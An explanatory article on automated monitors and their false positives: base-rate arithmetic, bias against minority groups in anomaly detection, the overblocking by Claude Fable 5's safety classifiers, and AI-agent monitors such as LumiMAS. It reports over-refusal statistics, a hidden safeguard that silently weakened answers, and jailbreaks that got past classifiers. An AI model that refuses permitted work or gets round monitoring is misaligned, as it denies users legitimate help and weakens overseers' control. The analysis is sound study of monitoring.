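# Monitors that mistake unusual but harmless behaviour for misbehaviour

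## How a monitor turns unusual behaviour into an alarm

Banks run automated monitors on card payments, social platforms on posts, welfare agencies on benefit claims, and AI companies on users' requests and their models' actions. A monitor scores each case and raises a flag when the score passes a limit. Every monitor makes mistakes, and people, tasks and software agents that differ from the data it treats as normal are often wrongly flagged at a higher rate than others.

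On 23 October 2026 a security researcher known as @log4j wrote that OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse". He had been using the company's models to study the software on his own television, a 2025 Samsung, and had published the results two days before the ban. He also lost about 500 dollars of credit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), reported that OpenAI restored the account eleven days later and apologised. In the meantime, an OpenAI researcher known as roon had attributed such blocks to a boundary that is hard to draw, and said the company's coding model had never ruled out reverse engineering (taking a finished product apart to learn how it works). OpenAI's apology did not mention reverse engineering, so the idea that it led to the ban is an inference, but an easy one to make, because taking a device's code apart looks, step by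 step, a lot like preparing to break into it.

### The terms

A *monitor* is a system that scores inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. *Misbehaviour* is conduct that breaks a stated rule or causes the harm the monitor is meant to catch, however common or rare it is. *Atypical* means rare, or far from the centre of the data that a monitor treats as normal, whether or not it is harmful. Taking a television's software apart, for example, is atypical but need not be misbehaviour. Spam is misbehaviour even on services where it is typical. Much of the trouble with monitors comes from using one property as a proxy for the other.

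A *false positive* is a harmless case that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, overall or within one group. The *detection rate* is the share of misbehaviour that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, calls the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate" and reports a "miss rate", which is one minus the detection rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are misbehaviour. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are misbehaviour.

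People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. A false-positive rate of 1% means that one in every hundred harmless cases sets off an alarm. A monitor with that rate can easily be wrong in 99 alarms out of 100.

Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate, because reviewers can estimate it from a sample of flags, while the detection rate depends on cases that nobody noticed. OpenAI runs a monitor over its own internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company admitted it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour that monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

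### Three routes to a flag

Some monitors are built without any examples of misbehaviour. The builder collects examples of ordinary activity, called *reference data* or a baseline, and gives each new case an *anomaly score* that measures how far it lies from them. For a single measurement, such as the number of files an employee opens in a day, the score can be the distance from the average in standard deviations. Many measurements require a more elaborate method. An isolation forest, for example, cuts the data at random places and counts the cuts needed to separate one point from all the others, with fewer cuts meaning a more unusual point. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case and then rebuilds it. The rebuilding error serves as the score, on the assumption that common patterns compress better than unusual ones.

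Computer security adopted this approach early. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described it as "declaring everything that is unusual for the subject (computer, user, etc.) suspect". Such a monitor can catch a new kind of attack, or an insider who abuses legitimate access in ways no written rule covers. But nothing in its score distinguishes a new attack from a harmless new habit. Axelsson also pointed out that a patient attacker can gradually train such a system to treat the attack as normal.

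For text, a common anomaly score is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the last token is replaced with one of probability 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20, so a single odd word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. Filters that look for machine-made attack strings in prompts flag high perplexity, while many detectors of AI-written text flag low perplexity, on the premise that machine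 prose is more predictable than human prose. These detectors risk wrongly flagging people who write very plainly.

Another method is to train a *classifier* on examples labelled harmful or harmless. An algorithm finds features that separate the two groups, then scores each new case by how much it resembles the harmful examples. A case's rarity need not affect its score. But a harmless case can score high if it resembles the harmful examples, especially when the training data included few harmless cases of its kind. For example, if hardly any of the harmless examples mention viruses, mentioning them raises a case's score.

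A monitor's training labels need not come from real incidents. For its Claude Fable 5 biology classifier, Anthropic wrote rules separating allowed from restricted content, then developed training data from them. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company also sets the boundary to include a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks material that is very likely benign. Some false positives are therefore a policy choice, and a better algorithm would not remove them unless the policy also changed.

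The newest method is to have a *language model judge a transcript*, a record of what a user or an agent did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a shell command or fetches a web page, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that persuasive wording cannot sway the verdict. The second model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. Only flagged actions get a slower second pass, in which the model reasons before answering.

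The quick pass alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the slower pass cut the rate to 0.4%. But among 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, but an increase is to be expected, because a second check that clears harmless actions will also clear some harmful ones.

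What a judge like this treats as unusual depends on its instructions as well as its training. By default, the auto-mode judge treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. Until someone lists the firm's own server in the settings, an engineer who sends files there may appear to be leaking them.

Real systems often combine these designs. In all of them, someone sets a threshold, or writes an instruction that acts like one, and the monitor raises an alarm for every case that crosses it.

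### Why most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 contain misbehaviour, and has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100 bad sessions, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999 sessions. Of roughly 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, so the precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to open more than a hundred flagged sessions, on average, to find one that contains misbehaviour.

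Written out, with $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so lowering the false-positive rate can raise precision far more than improving detection. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision from 0.9% to only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, with detection unchanged, would raise it to about 8%. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

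Axelsson made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attacks a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of one record in 50,000. Even a detector that never missed an attack could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, around 2% of its alarms would be real, and he remarked that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise an attack.

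He then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while some systems of other kinds came close to meeting it. This comparison was weak evidence even then, because the anomaly results came from one study of two statistical tools. His evidence on how people react to false alarms came from other fields, namely power stations, mills and ships, where operators seemed to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. But the arithmetic does not depend on any of this evidence, and it applies to every kind of monitor.

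A monitor's precision depends on how common misbehaviour is among the cases it checks, so a published precision figure seldom holds in other settings. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, tested a language-model judge with a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue, which gives a precision of about 60%. A guard that matched fixed patterns detected 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking cases at random.

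The benchmark treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, which it may be for some deployments. But if the same judge reviewed the million sessions above, where one in 10,000 is bad, the lower base rate alone would reduce its precision from 60% to under 0.2%.

### Why small groups get more of the wrong flags

The base-rate sum predicts about 10,000 wrong flags and is silent on who receives them. A small model can fill that in. Suppose that:

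1. All the users in question are harmless, and the monitor gives each of them an anomaly score.
2. For 95% of users, the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. For the other 5%, the scores have the same spread but a mean of 1.5, because these users write, work or spend in a way that is less common in the reference data.
4. The operator wants a false-positive rate of 1% overall and sets a single threshold to get it.

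The threshold that does this is about 2.65. Among a million harmless users, the outcome is as follows.

| Group | Users | False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950,000 | about 0.4% | about 3,800 | 38% |
| Minority | 50,000 | about 12.5% | about 6,250 | 62% |

Members of the minority are about thirty times as likely to be wrongly flagged as members of the majority. Nobody intended this gap, and the overall rate is the one the operator chose. The gap is so large because thresholds sit far out in the tail of the curve, which falls steeply there, so a modest shift in the average greatly changes the share of scores beyond the threshold.

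A stricter alarm threshold reduces false positives for both groups but increases the relative disparity between them. At a threshold of 3.5, the overall false-positive rate falls to about 0.14%, while the minority's share of false positives rises to about 84% and the ratio of its false-positive rate to the majority's rises to nearly 100.

Alarms about minority users are also less likely to be real. If one user in 10,000 misbehaves in each group and the monitor detects 90% of the misbehaviour, then at the original threshold about 2.2% of alarms about majority users would be real, compared with 0.07% of alarms about minority users. A reviewer who treats the two kinds of alarm alike gives those about minority users about thirty times too much weight relative to the others. *Calibration* is the adjustment of scores and thresholds so that an alarm means what the operator says it means, both overall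 and within each group. Setting a separate threshold for each group is one form of calibration.

*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) traces a shift like the 1.5 above to a confusion between statistical and social minorities. Outlier detectors look for statistical minorities, meaning rare points, on the assumption that rarity signals risk. Ethnic and other social minorities are also rare in the data, so detectors pick them up too. In a simulation with two groups, the smaller group's scores rose as the gap in size widened, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's. Deleting the group label does little to help, because other features, such as postcode, partly encode it, and each gives the minority another way to stand out.

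*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) offers a related explanation for photographs of faces. African Americans made up less than 15% of one dataset but many of the people flagged as outliers. The paper conjectures that a network with limited capacity for compression uses it on the features of the more numerous groups and reconstructs other faces poorly. Irrelevant differences can have the same effect. People in unusual hats were also flagged as outliers.

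The effect depends on the detector, however. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, created artificial populations with 1,000 people in each of two groups and the same share of true outliers in both. They then deleted up to 80% of one group at random and ran four detectors on the remaining data. The isolation forest flagged the smaller group far more often, and more often wrongly. A plain autoencoder did the same to a milder degree. Local outlier factor, which compares each point only with its nearest neighbours, produced more false positives in the larger group. The fourth detector, which Shekhar and colleagues had designed to equalise flag rates between groups, kept those rates even.

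Ding and colleagues also raised one group's average on the features that indicate risk, which is close to what the two-group model assumes. When other features kept the groups well apart, none of the detectors became less fair. A detector that can distinguish two clusters in effect measures each person against their own cluster. The two-group model therefore describes a monitor that holds everybody to one standard. Many monitors do this, including any that reduces a text to its perplexity under a single language model. Whether a given monitor does so depends on its design and data, and finding out requires testing.

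A group can be wrongly flagged more often even if its average is the same as everyone else's. If the minority in the model had the same mean as the majority but a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold of 2.65 would wrongly flag nearly 4% of its members, about ten times the majority's rate. Ding and colleagues found a similar effect when they increased one group's variance. That group got more false positives when the true outliers were scattered through the data, but most of the disparity disappeared when the outliers formed a tight cluster of their own.

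### False-positive burden

A false-positive rate describes a single check. What wrong flags cost a group over time depends on two further things, how often the monitor checks its members and how much damage each flag does. The *false-positive burden* of a group is the product:

$$\text{burden} = \text{false-positive rate} \times \text{number of checks} \times \text{harm per wrong flag}.$$

The more actions a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions it reviews. If these errors were independent, a session with 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. Some of those denials were surely correct, so 10% is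 not a false-positive rate, but it gives an idea of how small rates per action add up over a session.

The assumption that checks are independent is also optimistic. Someone with an unusual dialect, trade or set of tools brings it to every check, so the monitor is likely to flag the same people repeatedly. If the monitor in the two-group model checked every user 20 times a year, it would wrongly flag the average majority user about once in twelve years and the average minority user two or three times a year.

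Shekhar and colleagues warn that checks can also increase through a feedback loop. Investigators find more offenders in the group they search harder. When they use the flagged cases as training labels for the next system, it learns to focus on that group, and the search intensifies.

Monitors differ most in how much harm each false flag does. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. Anthropic says this typically takes one retry. The agent stops and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In November 2026, by contrast, Google's anti-hijacking systems wrongly suspended a developer's account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, wrote that this revived the fear that one automated flag can shut a person out of their mail, photos and files, and every other service they log in to through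 Google. Google's monitor could have a false-positive rate hundreds of times lower than auto mode's and still do more harm.

An average over all users hides most of this. In the two-group model, an operator who looked only at the overall rate would see 1% and might well be satisfied. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from June 2026, found an average false-positive rate of 36% across 120 harmless exam questions, with rates ranging from 0% in mathematics to 100% in high-school biology. That average depends on the mix of subjects, which was 15 questions from each.

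A lower average makes it easier to overlook a group that is doing badly. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from its own employees' work. Suppose that 1% of harmless actions came from people with very unusual projects, and that the judge wrongly blocked a fifth of those actions. These people would find the tool close to unusable, but they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the average.

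## Claude Fable 5: safety classifiers that blocked ordinary biology and coding

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a language model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that kept it from answering on certain subjects. The classifiers also blocked a lot of harmless biology and coding work, and Anthropic has spent the months since trying to narrow them.

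### What happens to a flagged request

The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, they trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model (train a rival model on Claude's answers), and work that speeds up frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Developers who use the model through its programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

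After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may set off the classifier again because the original message is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote.

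Anthropic had run classifiers before with very few false alarms. Its first *constitutional classifiers*, which were built from written rules, as Fable 5's biology classifier was, raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next version works in two stages, like the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. A probe, which is a classifier that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier checks the request and the answer together. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new version was also harder to break, even though it produced fewer false positives.

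Those classifiers covered a narrow area, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers covered much more. In its launch post, Anthropic said that it now worried about well-resourced groups using its models for risky biological research, and that the models had become able to do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. It outperformed specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic made Fable 5 fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that this was too broad.

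Anthropic meant to allow more in cybersecurity, where it relied on the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a diagram that arranges requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifier starts blocking well before the point where real danger begins, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This lets fewer harmful requests slip past, and it limits the harm from some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would block many more benign requests.

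### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every fallback, including the correct ones (The Hacker News, 2026), so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the classifiers wrongly disrupted, not a false-positive rate.

The figure is also an average over all users, most of whom do not ask about biology. If biology came up in 4 sessions in 100, every one of them could fall back and the average would still be below 5%. Counting by session also loses detail, since a session with one blocked request counts the same as a session with thirty.

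### A test with 120 exam questions

Measuring a false-positive rate requires cases that everyone agrees are harmless, and school exams are a good source. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous author, used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exams. The author sent each question to Fable 5 separately through Claude Code and asked for a one-letter reply. As a control, the author sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 through the same software.

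| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 | Questions blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
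| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about which senses depend on chemicals. Opus 4.8 answered everything, so the author could attribute the blocks to Fable 5's classifiers rather than a fault in the test software.

The test used only fifteen questions per subject. If the classifiers blocked 85% of high-school biology questions, they would still block all fifteen about one time in eleven. The most striking finding, that school biology was blocked more often than virology, is weaker than it looks, because a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if the classifiers treated the two subjects alike. The questions were also the first in each file instead of a random sample, and the test was run at a single point in time, while Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Still, no plausible correction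 for these problems would make the block rate for biology low.

The zero for computer security came from questions that tested textbook knowledge. However, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his early tests Fable 5 handed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. This is one expert's first impression, but the two results suggest that the cyber classifier reacted more to practical tasks than to the subject itself.

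### What the classifiers did to benchmark scores

Organisations that rank AI models soon had better evidence than a pseudonymous test could provide. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The organisations had to decide how to handle flagged questions, which produced either a refusal or an answer from a different model.

The testing company Vals AI published two versions of Fable 5's scores, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The two versions differ only in how they treat refusals, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37% of those questions.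 This is independent support for the 120-question test.

Other evaluators saw the same concentration in science. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first with the fallback answers included. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 sometimes happened mid-task, and only a separate log entry recorded it.

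Those results also give a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers the pass rate. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the agent tasks that it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to a weaker model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, when Fable 5's safeguard against helping to develop frontier AI detected such a request, the model gave a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), described a huge outcry. Anthropic had apologised by 11 June, two days after the launch, and said that these flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those in biology and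 cybersecurity did.

Anthropic hid the safeguard partly to limit false positives. Users who can see a block can keep rephrasing until something gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with what it called "very few false positives". Its statement included no figure.

This is a trade-off, but a wrong flag does more harm when a researcher unknowingly gets a weakened answer than when they see a fallback notice. A researcher who sees the notice can use another tool, while one who doesn't know the answer was weakened may build on it, and will blame the model or themselves when the work fails. They also wouldn't report the error, so Anthropic would lose its best source of information about false positives, and no outsider could check the claim that there were few.

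Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic defends them by arguing that its model could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, although it is uncertain how severe that risk is. It says the targets are narrow, such as the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and expects the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected.

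### The July classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

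By Anthropic's own account, accepting these extra false positives added little direct protection. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor, reaching only into the safety margin. It still had strong reasons to close the gap, since the model had been offline for more than two weeks. Wrongly blocked debugging sessions are harder to notice than a single jailbreak that a government can read about in a report, because they are scattered among users who mostly never hear of each other.

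After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block, in four categories:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). "Dual use" means that the same help can serve good or harmful ends. The classifiers should block these as well.
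- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the safety margin.
- *Benign uses*, such as debugging, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are not meant to block these, though some will fall within the margin.

The high-risk category includes the daily work of many honest professionals. Anthropic writes that whether a case is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A request rarely contains reliable evidence of either. A security tester hired by a bank and a thief planning to rob it may type the same words, and a classifier that receives only those words must treat them alike.

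### Narrower classifiers in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier. To build it, the company rewrote the underlying rules to detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

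If the new classifier misses no more misuse than the old one did, about 85% of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been turning away were ones that Anthropic is now willing to let it answer. But a classifier can also reduce fallbacks by missing more misuse, and Anthropic did not publish the rate of missed misuse from before or after the change. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

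Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was better at hacking, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. It still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic did loosen one restriction, by letting anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The rest of the improvement is harder to judge, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Read literally, this leaves out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. After the July relaunch, the company had used the term for any benign prompt that its classifiers blocked. Under the narrower definition, reported false positives can fall even if a wider margin blocks more harmless requests.

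The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's help pages, where it reports, as of September 2026, that false-positive rates are lowest for the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers. This implies that cybersecurity now has the highest rate, and that biology went from the most overblocked subject to one of the least in three months. That is possible after an 85% cut, but the count may leave out a virologist whose ordinary work still falls back. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests that these three classifiers block before any answer appears, so a harmless user in one of these fields may pay for a refusal.

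The basic arrangement has not changed since then. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 lacks them, and Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that it is available only to authorised organisations. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 also has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5.

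### Verified access for professionals

When the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, a company can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic had started doing this in April with Project Glasswing, which gave an early Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later set out plans for wider access. Two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, now give approved applicants a model with looser safeguards in their field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the company had recently expanded both.

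Verification can remove many false positives without improving the classifier, because it takes people with a known legitimate purpose out of the group the classifier has to judge. It is least helpful to people whose legitimacy is hard to document. The November announcement invites organisations to apply, and a student, or a hobbyist who studies his own television at home, will probably find it harder to qualify than a drug company. Verification also does not cover every model. According to Anthropic's help page for the Opus models, Opus 5.5 is not yet part of the cyber programme, so a verified tester who wants looser safeguards has to use an older model.

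A softer form of the same idea is to adjust the classifiers according to how much an account is trusted. Anthropic says it is working on "a range of account trust signals" for the Opus models but doesn't list them. Such signals could spare regular customers many wrong flags. Depending on what the signals are, they could also shift errors onto new users and people with unusual accounts.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

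Anthropic defends the broad launch mostly on grounds of timing. It released Fable 5 in June with crude classifiers instead of holding it back for weeks or months to build precise ones. It did so because people in every other field would benefit at once, and because a single case of serious misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. A biologist who got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 was no worse off than before the launch.

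This argument works best for someone typing questions into an app. In the 120-question test, each block arrived as an error message, and the test's author warned that one such error can make a job fail when it involves several agents that depend on each other. The Batch questioned more broadly how much of the advertised capability users receive. Safeguards that reroute incident response also hold back defenders, whom Anthropic wants to help.

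The blocks may also have held back attackers, but this is difficult to establish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes many hacking operations that used Claude, including Russian espionage, but none that used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic can reasonably take this as a sign that its safeguards worked. However, Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and the attackers were able to carry out their operations with Anthropic's less guarded models.

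The August update partly supports both sides. Anthropic narrowed the classifiers within two months, as it had promised, so the broad version was temporary. The update also suggests that most of the original biology blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. The two sides still disagree about whether a precise classifier could have been ready in June, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

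### Research that nobody could label

A question about giraffes is plainly harmless, so blocking it was a mistake. But the biology section of the September misuse report describes five cases in which even a long investigation did not establish whether the requests were harmless. All five involved Anthropic's less guarded models.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The applicants proposed to alter the virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was worried partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the applicants appeared to be civilians. In another case a researcher spent weeks with Claude planning experiments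 on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The stronger models' classifiers still had an effect, since the whole exchange took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models.

The classifiers let other work through. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but knowing what the gene does is just as useful to someone trying to preserve or strengthen its effect. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, by their account largely for medical purposes. The classifier mostly did not interfere with them because Anthropic had designed it to guard against known biological weapons.

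Anthropic calls these people working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that it was "an incredibly nuanced situation". But Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the open question as settled.

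The researchers clearly misbehaved in one sense, because they broke a stated rule by using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. That was the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. But the classifiers exist to prevent biological harm, and by that standard nobody can say whether blocking the chikungunya application was a false positive or whether letting the orthopoxvirus application through was a miss. For research like this, Anthropic can measure how well a classifier follows its written rules, but not how often it is right about harm. A larger test set would not help, because the correct labels for its cases would also be unknown.

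Much of the evidence Anthropic found outside the requests was also ambiguous. The bird flu researcher had a privacy-focused email provider, an automatically generated username and a connection through rented American servers. Anthropic took these as signs that the researcher knew they needed a covert identity, but any scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude. The need to hide a location doesn't so easily explain why the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep its descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. Institutional ties are also a weak signal. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

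Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. In the meantime, it has used its findings from the five cases to strengthen its safeguards. Research that may have been legitimate could therefore affect which scientists Anthropic flags next.

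## Monitors of AI agents: when a new tool or task looks like an attack

Unlike Fable 5's classifiers, which check what people ask of a model, some monitors check what AI agents do. An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a web search or a database. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work to each other. Developers constantly change these systems by adding a tool or rewriting an instruction, and a harmless change can make every later run look different from the runs the monitor learned from.

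### From a log to an anomaly score

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents an anomaly detector for multi-agent systems. It logs an event whenever the application or one of its agents starts or finishes, and whenever an agent calls a language model or uses a tool.

LumiMAS then computes 35 measurements from the log for each agent's turn, including how long the turn took, how many tokens it used, how many different tools the agent called and how often they failed. Some are crude, such as the number of times "Error" appears in the output. Separately, a small language model converts everything the agents write into *embeddings*, lists of 384 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

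One autoencoder reads the measurements in order and another reads the embeddings. Each reduces the whole run to a short code. For a travel-planning application, the codes were 64 and 32 numbers long. A third autoencoder takes both codes together as its input. If it receives the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and rebuilds them as $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$, the anomaly score is the average squared error:

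$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

For example, if the numbers 1, 0 and 2 come back as 1, 0.5 and 1, the squared errors are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the score, which is their average, is about 0.42. Training reduces this error on normal runs only, so an unfamiliar run tends to score high, whatever its purpose.

Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each of seven applications. They trained the autoencoders only on harmless runs but set the threshold using a further 200 runs, half of which contained an attack or another failure.

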